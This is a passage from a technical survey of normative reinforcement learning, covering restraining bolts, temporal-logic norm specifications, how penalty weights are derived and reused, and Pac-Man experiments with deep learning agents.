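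The conflict arises because runs differ in length. Giving the merchant a reward of r at every step without a violation is the same as giving it r at every step and subtracting r for each violation. If all runs had the same length, the regular reward would add up to the same total for every policy and would not affect the choice between them. Here, the merchant receives more of it in a longer run.

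The figure of 103.14 depends on the questionable assumption that the bolt starts rewarding the merchant again one step after the merchant takes the wood. The ordinary automaton for an "always" formula would not do this, because such a formula, once false, stays false for the rest of the run. The merchant would then lose six rewards by disobeying instead of one. The lower limit would fall to about 22.0, and any r between 22.0 and 59.99 would meet both demands.

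But Neufeld and colleagues leave out a fourth policy, which is to stall for a while and then do the job. If the merchant can still fight its way out after a failed escape, stalling for one step earns r immediately and delays everything else by a step. This is worth r + 0.9V₁, which exceeds V₁ when r is above about 21.6. Protecting the tree requires a reward of about 22.0, so any reward large enough to protect it also makes stalling profitable. The margin is thin, but the conclusion that no r produces prompt compliance on this map still holds.

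Now suppose the bolt pays nothing for compliance and fines the merchant r for each violation. The values become

V₁ = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ = 75.37,
V₂ = 143.04 − 0.6561r,
V₃ = −50γ¹⁵ = −10.29.

Obeying is still better than disobeying only if r is above 103.14, but it is better than stalling for any value of r, so r no longer has an upper limit. Wasting a step now only multiplies 75.37 by 0.9. The table compares the two designs.

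| Policy | Reward of 50 per compliant step | Reward of 110 per compliant step | Penalty of 110 per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 401.0 | 791.8 | 75.4 |
| Disobey | 435.9 | 787.3 | 70.9 |
| Stall | 386.8 | 863.2 | −10.3 |

The merchant takes the wood under the smaller reward and stays on the dangerous square under the larger one. Obeying is the best of the three options only under the penalty.

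A single bonus at the end of a compliant run would also discourage delay, since discounting shrinks a late bonus. But the merchant could lose that bonus only once, so after felling one tree it would have no reason to spare the next.

Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance means that an agent no longer earns rewards by waiting, but it may still have other reasons to wait. If the penalties on every route to the market exceed what the agent would gain there, the best policy is to stay near home, as the merchant did when its only norm was the ban on dangerous squares. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the same problem in language-model agents and calls it the inaction trap. When agents were trained on penalties alone, with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run. Agents trained with both penalties and outcome rewards completed most of their simulated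 administration and customer-service tasks with almost no violations.

Li and Shi advise designers to penalise forbidden actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps at all. Achievement obligations go against this advice, since an agent breaks one by failing to do something. The deadline makes them less risky than a general penalty for idleness, because a merchant who is still at home at sunset also incurs the penalty.

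### An obligation as a liability to sanction

The switch from reward to penalty has a precedent in philosophical logic. In 1958 Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining "obligatory" and "forbidden" in terms of ordinary necessity and a sanction. Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, summarises the definition: an action is forbidden if doing it entails the sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, gives Anderson's 1967 version as a formula,

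O A = ¬A → V,

where V stands for "the violation" or "the bad thing". The arrow is relevant implication, which demands a real connection between its two sides. With the ordinary arrow, ¬A → V would be true whenever A was, and everything that happened to be the case would be obligatory. The bolt that pays on an empty road has a similar trouble with if-then statements whose condition is false.

Neufeld and colleagues represent sanctions as numerical penalties. Their normative restraining bolt (NRB) is a pair ⟨L, {(ψ₁, −r₁), …, (ψₙ, −rₙ)}⟩, where L is the labelling function, each ψᵢ is a violation specification and each penalty weight rᵢ is positive. The agent learns over the extended MDP as before, and loses rᵢ whenever the automaton for ψᵢ reaches an accepting state. Because each automaton is a table, training requires no logical reasoning, unlike methods that call a theorem prover in every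 new state.

Anderson's theory has one unspecified sanction, whereas an NRB has a separate penalty for each norm, which is useful for contrary-to-duty obligations. The penalty is only one term in the agent's total, so a large enough task reward can outweigh it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes an earlier method of Neufeld's that prevents such trade-offs by keeping one Q-function for reward and another for expected violations. The agent finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses among them by reward.

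### Violation formulas and exceptions

Negating a compliance formula gives the corresponding violation specification. The three formulas in the table below, when negated, give the violation specifications listed in the first section. The compliance formulas for norms with deadlines also use the operator "release". The formula φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the step at which φ first becomes true, or to the end of the run if φ never does.

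| Norm | Compliance formula |
|---|---|
| Punctual: α whenever β | □(β → α) |
| Maintenance: from β onwards, α until δ | □(β → (δ R α)) |
| Achievement: after β, α before δ | □(β → (α R ¬δ)) |

A maintenance obligation still applies at the step where its deadline arrives, so a passenger who unfastens their seat belt at the step when the sign goes off has broken the rule. An achievement obligation, however, must be met before that step.

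An agent cannot violate a permission, so a permission needs its own formula. Suppose the norm base forbids α when β₁ holds, so the bolt contains the pair (◇(α ∧ β₁), −r). To permit α when β₂ also holds, Neufeld and colleagues add the exception specification (◇(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂), +r). When an agent uses the permission, both formulas become true at the same step, and the reward cancels the penalty.

The designer can thus add an exception without rewriting the prohibition, but has to keep the two numbers equal. If two separate permissions cover the same act, the agent loses r once and gains it twice, so it receives a net reward of r for something the norm base only permits. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, discuss building exceptions into the condition of the norm itself, so that the violation specification becomes ◇(α ∧ β₁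 ∧ ¬β₂). This avoids the double reward, though they warn that listing every exception may be tedious.

### What happens after a violation

A violation specification begins with "eventually", so once it is true it remains true. Its automaton enters an accepting state and never leaves it. Without some correction, the bolt would penalize the merchant at every later step, even after the merchant had stopped offending. A second offence would then add no further penalty, so an agent that had broken a norm once would have no reason to comply with it again.

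Neufeld and colleagues therefore move the automaton out of the accepting state as soon as it arrives. For punctual obligations, achievement obligations and permissions, the automaton returns to its start state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force.

Suppose the obligation to wear a seat belt is triggered when the sign comes on, and a passenger unfastens the belt for three time steps mid-flight while the sign is lit. If the automaton returns to its previous state after each violation, the passenger gets three fines, one for each step. If it returns to the start, the passenger gets only one, because the obligation doesn't apply again until the next time the sign comes on.

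The rule for maintenance obligations has a gap, however, if the belt is already open when the sign comes on. The trigger and the violation then fall on the same step, so the state just before the violation is the start state. The automaton returns to that state, and the passenger can leave the belt open until the sign goes off with only one penalty. A label that stays true for as long as the sign is lit closes the gap, because every step then triggers the obligation again. The same formula can therefore be strict or lax depending on how its labels are defined. The 2024 case studies do not test this because they include no maintenance obligation.

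An achievement obligation would have the opposite problem if its automaton returned to the previous state, *Pending*, after a violation. *Sundown* stays true all night, so the automaton would punish a late merchant at every step until it reached the market. If the automaton returns to *Idle* instead, a merchant on the road is punished once, but a merchant still at home is punished at every step, because the trigger and the deadline are now both true and each step counts as a new violation.

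In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use a monitor for safety rules that does not reset after a breach. Instead, it gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run. A self-driving car that has run a red light, for example, should not be able to return to a positive total reward. The first breach therefore carries a larger penalty, and later breaches add none. This suits rules whose first breach is a disaster, but it gives a guest who has arrived late no incentive to apologise.

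### Three norm bases for the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested NRBs on a larger map of the Travelling Merchant, with several trees and rocks and two dangerous areas on the most profitable route. They made every escape attempt fail. After 3,000 episodes of training without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits. They then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three norm bases, choosing the penalty weights by trial and error. In the table, *attack* holds while bandits are attacking, and *wood* holds while the merchant is carrying wood.

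| Norm base | Formulas and their rewards | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | ◇danger: −5; ◇(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload): −120 | Hands over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoids the second |
| Environmentally friendly | ◇(tree ∧ extract): −100; ◇(tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬wood): +100 | Extracts wood once |
| Early | ◇(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)): −50 | Takes a shorter, less profitable route and reaches the market by sunset |

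The "pacifist" norm base contains a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant should stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it should negotiate by giving up its inventory. In their earlier study, Neufeld and colleagues had tried to express this pair in a single temporal formula, with poor results. A formula that demands full compliance is equivalent to the ban on danger alone, since a merchant who never enters a dangerous area never needs to negotiate. On that map the merchant could not have left the area around its home. Dropping the ban and keeping only the second duty let the merchant walk through both dangerous areas, as long as it gave up its goods. (They worked out these paths by hand, because the shielding software they wanted to use was unfinished.)

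Separate penalties avoid both results. For each step in danger, the merchant receives a penalty of 5 if it unloads and 125 if it is under attack and does anything else. There is no penalty for staying out of danger. The primary duty has the smaller weight because the weights have to overcome temptations, and a merchant with a full load has much to gain by fighting. Resetting is essential here as well. Neufeld and colleagues note that without it the merchant would have entered the second dangerous area, since it would have faced punishment either way after the first.

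They also had to configure the environment so that the merchant kept moving towards the market, which forced it through the first dangerous area. The experiment therefore shows that the merchant chooses well once it is on the road, but not that the norms and task reward together would make it leave home.

In the "environmentally friendly" case, the exception cancels the penalty for the first piece of wood. Once the merchant is carrying wood, the exception no longer applies, and taking more would bring a penalty of 100. The merchant used the permission once and then took no more wood. The "early" case uses the market norm compiled by hand in the first section, and a penalty of 50 was enough to make the merchant give up the more profitable route.

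Neufeld and colleagues show one path on one map for each norm base, without violation counts or a comparison across repeated training runs. The results show that NRBs can produce the intended behaviour for exceptions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations, all of which are difficult for other methods. The experiments do not test reuse, because each merchant trained from scratch on the same map with weights chosen for it.

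### Norms that name actions

Three of the five formulas in the table mention one of the merchant's actions, *extract* or *unload*. To allow this, Neufeld and colleagues changed the automaton to read the chosen action as well as the labels of the current state. The original bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues had its own features, separate from the agent's, but an automaton that reads *extract* depends on part of a particular agent's design.

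Naming the action avoids two problems from the earlier study, where Neufeld and colleagues had only state labels and so had to describe an action by what it changes. They described extracting wood as "being at a tree now and at a piece of wood at the next step". A merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood is already lying also fits that description, so a merchant carrying wood could not have made this harmless move. They described unloading as "having goods now and none at the next step", which a merchant who entered the dangerous area empty-handed could never satisfy.

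The same automaton can fail when someone attaches it to another agent. Suppose a new merchant has no *extract* action but has one called *chop*. The label *extract* is never true, so the automaton for ◇(tree ∧ extract) never leaves its start state, and the merchant can clear the forest without a recorded violation. Obligations fail in the opposite way. If the new merchant has no *unload* action, ¬unload is always true, and the merchant receives a penalty of 120 at every step of every attack, whatever it does. Only this second failure shows up in the violation count, so a prohibition that names an action is more dangerous to reuse without checking than an obligation that does.

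The earlier study also contains a remedy. Its norm required the merchant to negotiate, and a separate rule counted unloading in a dangerous area as negotiating. Such "counts as" rules are called constitutive norms. If the automaton reads *negotiate*, a designer can keep it unchanged for a new agent and replace only the rule, so that paying a toll or dropping a bag counts instead. The 2025 version of the NRB can include such rules in its labelling function, which takes both the state and the action as input. Someone still has to decide which of each new agent's actions count as negotiating and write the rule.

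Later norm bases still depend on actions. In their 2026 work on Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues include a norm that Pac-Man must perform the action *stop* after eating a ghost, which requires a version of the game where standing still is a move. The "early" norm, however, depends only on *home*, *market* and *sundown*, so it can apply to any agent that travels between the two places.

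## Penalty weights: why they depend on the task reward and the environment

A norm's penalty is harder to reuse than its automaton because the penalty works only if it outweighs what the agent can gain by breaking the norm. That gain depends on the task reward and the layout of the environment, so a penalty that protects the trees on one map may be too small on another.

### An unchanged penalty in a changed world

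We can check this by hand on the small map that Neufeld and colleagues use, which has one rock and one tree. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting the wood and 100 for selling it six steps later, so it does better to obey the ban if the penalty r exceeds 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103.1 when γ = 0.9. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 104.

If the market price then doubles, the threshold becomes 50 + 200 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 156.3. If the price stays the same but the market moves three steps nearer, the sale comes sooner and is discounted less, so the threshold becomes 50 + 100 × 0.9³ = 122.9. In both cases, a merchant trained with the penalty of 104 learns to take the wood. The table gives the two policies' values under that penalty. Its last row changes the agent instead of the world, by making the merchant more patient.

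| Setting | Obey | Take the wood | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map and price | 75.4 | 74.8 | 103.1 |
| Market price doubled | 110.2 | 144.5 | 156.3 |
| Market three steps nearer | 88.3 | 100.7 | 122.9 |
| γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 139.4 | 178.0 | 144.1 |

Some changes are harmless. If the price halves, the threshold falls to about 76.6, and 104 is more than enough.

The failures in the table appear only if the merchant is retrained. A Q-table trained at the old price doesn't reflect the new one, so a merchant that keeps its old policy still leaves the tree alone. If the market has moved, this merchant may walk to the wrong square, but it will carry no wood. Retraining would correct the route but also teach the merchant that taking wood now increases its total reward.

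A large penalty would avoid some of this. At the original price, the threshold is below 150 however near the market is, so a penalty of 150 is enough for every market position. A designer who knows the highest possible market price can also set a penalty large enough to cover price changes. This works for a single ban on a small map, but when norms in a norm base conflict, some penalties also have an upper limit.

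### The general condition

Let T(π) be the task reward that policy π can expect from the start, discounted as usual, and let C(π) be its expected number of violations, where a violation at step t counts as γᵗ. The agent maximises T(π) − rC(π). A compliant policy π is then better than a policy ρ with more violations exactly when

r > (T(ρ) − T(π)) / (C(ρ) − C(π)).

The numerator is the task reward gained by breaking the norm, and the denominator is the number of extra violations. To be sufficient, the penalty must exceed the largest value of this ratio among the policies available to the agent. For the merchant, the numerator is 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰ and the denominator is γ⁴, which gives 50 + 100γ⁶ again.

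*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) uses this ratio to prove that a sufficient weight always exists in a finite decision problem. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies to compare, so there is a largest ratio. The proof gives a separate weight for each decision problem and no reason to think that one weight will work for several.

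A new task reward changes only the numerator of the formula, but a new map or different odds of an attack can change the denominator as well. Giving the agent an extra action adds new policies, and one of these may have a larger ratio than any existing policy.

The required penalty also depends on timing, because the agent discounts penalties as well as rewards. If a merchant gains something now and receives the penalty at sunset, ten steps later, it discounts the penalty to 35% of its value, so the penalty must be about 2.9 times the gain to offset it. Moving sunset later gives the merchant more time to comply but also weakens the penalty.

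### Ranking norms instead of pricing them

Neufeld and colleagues' 2025 version of the NRB, the ordered normative restraining bolt (ordered NRB), replaces trial and error with weights computed from the designer's ranking of the norms. Formally, it is a tuple ⟨L, {φ₁, …, φ_N}, >⟩, where L is a labelling function, φ₁, …, φ_N are violation specifications and > is a total order over them.

The method treats each norm as a separate objective. At every step the agent receives a vector of rewards, with one entry per norm and one for the task. A norm's entry is −1 if the agent has just violated it and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum of the entries, with weights (r₁, …, r_N, 1), is the reward of an ordinary NRB, so the agent's training does not have to change once the weights are known.

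Neufeld and colleagues look for weights that produce what they call a prioritized compliance policy. This policy has the fewest expected violations of the top-ranked norm, then, among policies tied on that norm, the fewest of the next, and so on down the ranking, with the task considered last. To find the weights, they adapt a procedure that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed for ranked moral values, such as safety and comfort in a self-driving car. The procedure computes every policy that could be optimal under some weights, picks the one that respects the ranking, and solves for the weights that make it optimal.

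### Convex hull value iteration

The first step relies on convex hull value iteration (CHVI). *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) introduces it with the example of a guinea pig that can run to one of four stashes of food. The stashes contain hay and carrot in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). Two weights that add up to 1 describe how much the guinea pig values hay and carrot. It should run to the pure hay if its weight for hay is above 0.6, to the pure carrot if its weight for carrot is above 0.6, and otherwise to (0.6, 0.6).

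No weighting of hay and carrot makes (0.7, 0.4) the best choice, although it offers more hay than (0.6, 0.6) and more carrot than (1, 0). The policies that are best for some weighting form the convex hull, and this one lies inside it. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that varying the weight of an ethical penalty likewise reaches only policies on the hull. A designer may therefore find that no penalty produces the compromise they want between norm and task. Strict rankings do not have this problem. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the policies a ranking selects are always on the hull.

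Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and action and keeps updating it from the best value available in the next state. CHVI stores a set of vectors, written Q°(s, a), and updates it by the rule

Q°(s, a) ← E[ r(s, a) + γ hull( ⋃ Q°(s′, a′) ) ],

where r(s, a) is the reward vector, the union is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and E averages over the possible next states. Each update works as follows:

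1. For every possible next state, pool the vectors of all its actions.
2. Discard any vector that is not the best for some choice of weights.
3. Multiply what remains by γ and by the probability of that next state, and combine the results across next states.
4. Add the reward vector for the present step.

The third step uses the transition probabilities, so whoever computes the weights this way needs a model of the merchant's world, even though the merchant learns by trial and error without one. Barrett and Narayanan mention that the hull technique could also work with learning methods that estimate values from experience.

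With violations first and task reward second, the vectors for the three policies on the small map are (0, 75.4) for obeying, (−0.66, 143.0) for taking the wood and (0, −10.3) for stalling on the dangerous square. Stalling is worse than obeying whatever the penalty, so only the first two vectors remain.

### The linear program

The last step is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which one minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities. With w = (r₁, …, r_N, 1) and V*(s) as the value vector of the prioritized compliance policy in state s, it reads:

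- minimise r₁ + … + r_N,
- subject to w · V*(s) ≥ w · V(s) + ε for every state s and every other value vector V on the hull,
- with every rᵢ greater than 0.

The number ε is a small positive margin that makes the chosen policy strictly better than its rivals. The small map has one inequality, 75.37 ≥ 143.04 − 0.6561r + ε, so r must be at least 103.14 plus about 1.5ε. If the market price doubles, the inequality becomes 110.24 ≥ 212.78 − 0.6561r + ε, and the program returns an r of about 156.3.

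Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weights because they assume that incentives cost the designer something. The smallest weights are a poor choice for a norm that has to work elsewhere, because they leave almost no slack. One of their examples has one state, several actions and three objectives. The third objective matters most, then the first, then the second. The right action earns (4, 3, 8) and another earns (5, 3, 2). Weights of (10, 1, 100) and of (3, 1, 4) both select the right action.

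Suppose the second objective is the agent's task, and the task reward for the other action rises from 3 to 25. Under the smaller weights, that action now scores 48 against 47, so the agent switches to it. Under the larger weights, it scores 275 against 843, so the agent keeps its original choice.

A thin margin also requires accurate learning. With a penalty of 104 on the original small map, obeying is worth only about 0.6 points more than taking the wood, out of roughly 75, so a small error in the Q-table would reverse the choice.

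### What the four theorems guarantee

Neufeld and colleagues prove four theorems about this construction. Two concern a maximally compliant policy, which minimizes the number of violations of each norm simultaneously.

| Theorem | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A maximally compliant policy minimises the expected discounted count of violations of each norm | Such a policy exists |
| 2 | A maximally compliant policy exists | In every state, at least one action is optimal for all the norms |
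| 3 | A prioritized compliance policy exists | The norms have a total order |
| 4 | Every policy that is optimal under the computed weights is a prioritized compliance policy | The weights come from the linear program for that environment |

Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes the result for norms without conflicts as minimising violations over time. This is slightly too strong, because Theorem 1 refers to discounted violations. With γ = 0.9, one violation at step 5 counts as 0.59, while two violations at step 20 count as 0.24 together. A policy with two late violations can therefore rank as more compliant than a policy with one early violation. The ranking can also change with the agent's discount factor.

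The count is also an average, so a merchant that breaks a norm once in every episode has the same undiscounted average as one that breaks it ten times in every tenth episode and never in the others. The 2026 paper on per-episode distributions makes this point about mean violation counts in general. For some norms, a community might find one pattern much worse than the other.

Theorem 4 applies to every state only if the linear program contains the inequalities for every state. In practice, Neufeld and colleagues include them only for states where an episode can begin, which in their experiments is the merchant's home. This makes the program much smaller, and the theorem still applies to a merchant that sets out from home.

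A merchant that starts elsewhere on the same map may need larger penalties. Suppose a second tree stands one step from the market but far from the usual route. For a merchant that starts at home, the detour may lose more points than the wood earns. For one that starts beside the tree, the wood is worth 50 + 100 × 0.9 = 140 points, so a penalty of 104 will not protect the tree.

The condition in Theorem 2 also determines when a penalty can safely be larger than necessary. If a maximally compliant policy exists, no other policy has fewer violations of any norm, so raising a penalty lowers every other policy's total at least as much as the compliant policy's. The designer can then add a wide margin to each weight. If two norms conflict, the policy that respects their ranking has to violate the lower-ranked norm more often than some other policy does, and raising the penalty for that norm can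 give the other policy the higher total.

### Three case studies

Neufeld and colleagues' first case is a conflict of this kind. The merchant should reach the market before sunset and stay out of dangerous areas, but the only way to the market leads through one. The researchers ranked the market norm higher. The procedure returned weights of 15.5 for the market norm and 57.5 for the ban on entering dangerous areas. After 10,000 episodes, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area but avoided the second, even though more resources lay that way, and reached the market on time.

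The more important norm has the smaller weight, probably because the merchant earns its points at the market, so the penalty for being late only has to add to an existing incentive. The penalty for danger, by contrast, has to outweigh all the extra resources beyond the second dangerous area. A weight therefore depends on the incentives it must overcome from the task and the other norms, and does not show how the designer ranked the norms.

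If the market paid less, a weight of 15.5 might no longer be enough to bring the merchant through the first dangerous area. The merchant would also stay near home if the weight for danger were raised far enough while the 15.5 stayed the same. In either case, the merchant would break the higher-ranked norm to obey the lower-ranked one.

The second case reuses the contrary-to-duty pair from 2024. The computed weights are 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to hand over the goods during an attack. In the third case, the ban on extracting wood has a weight of 88.1, and the exception for the first piece cancels this weight. The table compares these weights with the penalties that Neufeld and colleagues chose by hand in 2024.

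| Norm | Chosen by hand, 2024 | Computed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid danger, alongside the duty to hand over goods | 5 | 2.9 |
| Hand over goods when attacked | 120 | 67.7 |
| Extract no wood, with an exception for the first piece | 100 | 88.1 |
| Reach the market before sunset | 50, as the only norm | 15.5, alongside the ban on danger |
| Avoid danger, ranked below the market norm | no such case | 57.5 |

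The ban on danger has the same formula, ◇danger, and therefore the same automaton in both of the 2025 cases, but it needs a weight of 57.5 in one and 2.9 in the other. The contrary-to-duty case differs in two ways. A merchant that enters the second dangerous area must give up its goods or incur a further penalty, which removes most of the reason to go there. That case also used the option that keeps the merchant moving towards the market. Because both changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference in weight.

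Using the weight of 2.9 from the contrary-to-duty case in the conflict case would produce the wrong behaviour. By the linear program, the two weights in the conflict case must add up to at least 73, and with the other weight at 15.5 the total would be only 18.4. Using the conflict case's weight of 57.5 in the contrary-to-duty case should be safe. Neufeld and colleagues note that the order of the contrary-to-duty pair is irrelevant, which means that one policy is best for both norms, so a larger penalty does no harm.

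### The cost of computing the weights

Computing the two weights for the conflict case took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and just under 256 GB of memory. The other two cases ran on a machine with 16 GB of memory. In the worst case, every policy is optimal for some weights, and the hull contains all |A|^|S| policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With five actions and 400 states, that number has 280 digits.

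Real problems are usually far from this limit. Barrett and Narayanan tested CHVI on a small resource-gathering game, a forerunner of the Travelling Merchant, and found only six policies on the part of the hull that mattered. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues handled synthetic environments with up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, although the computation required grew exponentially with the number of objectives. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a particular problem needs.

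Neufeld and colleagues say the computation has to run only once, before training. This is true for a single environment, but it has to be repeated for each new map. For Pac-Man they judged CHVI infeasible, and in 2026 they searched for weights by sampling instead.

### Suspending a norm

One kind of change is cheap. Because the agent learns a separate Q-function for each norm, it can drop a norm from its decisions and take it up again later. At time t it chooses the action with the largest value of

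Q(s, a) + Σ rᵢ f(φᵢ, t) Qᵢ(s, a),

where Q estimates the task reward, Qᵢ is minus the expected discounted count of violations of norm i, and f(φᵢ, t) is 1 while the norm is in force and 0 while it is suspended. The designer may have to solve the linear program again with the suspended weights set to 0, but does not have to repeat CHVI.

The wood case tests this. The permission to take a first piece of wood came into force only after 15 time steps. The merchant passed the first tree without touching it, took wood from the second once the permission was active, and left the trees alone after that.

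This change was easy to accommodate. Each Q-function estimates what will happen if the merchant takes action a now and then follows its learned policy. Taking a piece of wood and then walking to the market as usual is one such case, so the old Q-functions estimate it correctly.

Suspending the ban on danger would be harder. The gain from the second dangerous area comes after a series of new steps, but the old Q-functions were computed as if the merchant would go back to avoiding danger after the first one. The merchant may therefore stay on the old route even though the better one is now allowed. An agent that kept the entire hull would avoid this problem, because the hull already contains an optimal policy for the new weights. Barrett and Narayanan present the ability to change weights at run time without relearning as a main advantage of CHVI.

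Someone also has to decide when to suspend a norm. Tulcan proposes a value-based version of the ordered NRB for circumstances that the designers of the norm base did not foresee. It treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation when those values justify it.

### Why a new environment is different

Suspending a norm changes only the weights. The vectors that the weights multiply depend on the map, the transition probabilities, the labels and the task reward, none of which the suspension changes. If the market moves or the sun sets earlier, the vectors are out of date, and so are the hull, the linear program and the Q-functions.

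A change in price falls in between. In Barrett and Narayanan's game, each resource is a separate objective. If the merchant's designer also treated wood sales and ore sales as separate objectives, a new price would only change a weight, and the existing hull would still apply. The designer would have to solve the linear program again, and the extra objectives would make the initial computation of the hull take longer.

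Another way to deal with changing prices is to keep violations and task reward separate, as the method with two Q-functions in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* does. That method can also include a threshold that a value must meet. The threshold for norms is counted in violations rather than points, so it stays the same when the market price doubles. But the estimates of those violations come from one environment, so the agent has to learn them again on a new map.

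## The same norms under different learning algorithms and inputs

The merchant's world is small enough for a table of Q-values and an exact calculation of the penalties. Neither is feasible in larger worlds, where agents usually learn with a neural network. In July 2026, Neufeld and colleagues presented a version of the normative restraining bolt for such agents. They tested the same norms with two learning algorithms, and tested some of them on agents that receive the game as a picture instead of a list of facts. This comes closer than any other work on restraining bolts to testing a fixed norm base on a changed agent.

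The test is narrow, however, because all the agents play in the same maze, with the same scoring and labels, and each one learns from scratch with the bolt attached. The results apply to reusing the norms when training a different kind of learner. They cannot show how a trained agent would behave in another maze.

### Six norm bases for Pac-Man

Pac-Man moves through a maze of 5 × 18 squares with 55 food pellets, two power pellets, a blue ghost and an orange ghost. It earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for each step. The ghosts move at random. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends and Pac-Man loses 500 points. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795, which is 550 for the food, 500 for clearing the maze and 800 for eating both ghosts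 twice, minus 55 for the steps.

The task reward thus gives Pac-Man a strong reason to eat ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues write four norms about eating them. The *vegan* norm forbids eating any ghost, and a permission makes an exception for blue ones. The *hungry* norm is an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. The *penalty* norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. The table lists their combinations of these norms and the highest score that the game's rules allow under each.

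| Norm base | Norms | Best behaviour | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | vegan | Eat no ghosts | 995 |
| Vegetarian | vegan, permission | Eat only blue ghosts | 1,395 |
| Hungry | hungry | Eat a ghost early, then any others | 1,795 |
| HungryVegan | hungry, vegan | Eat one ghost early, then no more | 1,195 |
| HungryVegetarian | hungry, vegan, permission | Eat a blue ghost early, and no orange ones | 1,395 |
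| HungryPenaltyVegan | hungry, vegan, penalty | Eat one ghost early, then stand still for a turn | 1,194 |

Only HungryVegan and HungryPenaltyVegan contain a real conflict, and in both the hungry norm takes priority. In HungryVegetarian, Pac-Man can satisfy every norm by eating a blue ghost first.

If *ghost* stands for eating a ghost of either colour, the violation specification for the hungry norm is

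◇(score0 ∧ (¬ghost U score100)).

This norm has the same form as the merchant's market norm, under which arriving at the step when the sun sets is too late. Eating a ghost adds 200 points, so the score passes 100 at the same step. If *score100* became true immediately, Pac-Man could never eat its first ghost in time. Many agents did learn to obey the norm, so the software's labels must avoid this problem, perhaps by reporting the score one step late.

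### Automaton states as inputs to a network

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the Q-table with a neural network that takes a description of the state and estimates Q(s, a) for every action. The algorithm stores recent moves in a memory and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive moves are too similar to be good training data.

The second algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a network to output a probability for each action. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. To avoid abrupt changes in the policy, it clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in each update. With ε = 0.2, for example, if a good action had a probability of 50%, raising it above 60% in one update does not improve the training objective any further.

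Both algorithms can use a bolt without modification. In the first set of experiments, the network receives 83 numbers that describe the game, such as the score and the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food. Each automaton adds one input per state, which is 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. Ten three-state automata therefore add only 30 inputs, and the network can treat similar situations alike, whereas a Q-table needs separate entries for every combination of states.

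In the second set, the network receives the screen. The software converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it to a third of its height and width, and stacks two consecutive frames to show movement. Three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, turn the frames into a list of numbers. The automaton states join this list before the final layers choose an action. The automata still read labels directly from the game, so they always receive the correct colour of an eaten ghost, even if the network cannot distinguish it in the images.

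### Why strict priority fails in risky worlds

The exact method for deriving penalties that Neufeld and colleagues published in 2025 requires too much computation for Pac-Man. They also abandoned it because it enforces a strict ranking, in which no gain on a lower-ranked norm or on the task can make up for any increase in violations of a higher-ranked one.

Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose top-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. If a collision is impossible in the garage and every trip carries some risk, however small, the car will never leave under this ranking. The task and the lower-ranked norms matter only when choosing between policies with exactly the same collision risk, and such ties are rare in an environment with random events.

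Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and a collision happens with probability p. Leaving discounting aside, a penalty r keeps the car parked only if r is greater than 10/p. The penalty must exceed 10,000 if the risk is one in a thousand, and 10 million if it is one in a million. Some penalty is enough for any given p above zero, but the required penalty grows as p shrinks, so no single penalty is enough for every p.

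Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the general result for an agent that considers one outcome so bad that any gamble with a chance ε > 0 of producing it is worse than every safe gamble. A single number per outcome cannot represent these preferences, so the agent needs two, one for safety and one for everything else.

The same problem arises in ethics. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers moral theories on which some reasons always outweigh others, such as an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts may never convict anyone, and if only certainty of innocence rules it out, the ban never applies. One could instead tolerate risks below some threshold, but then acts that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. For example, if a car's threshold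 is 1%, two trips with a 0.9% risk each are both permissible, but making both in one day carries a risk of about 1.8%.

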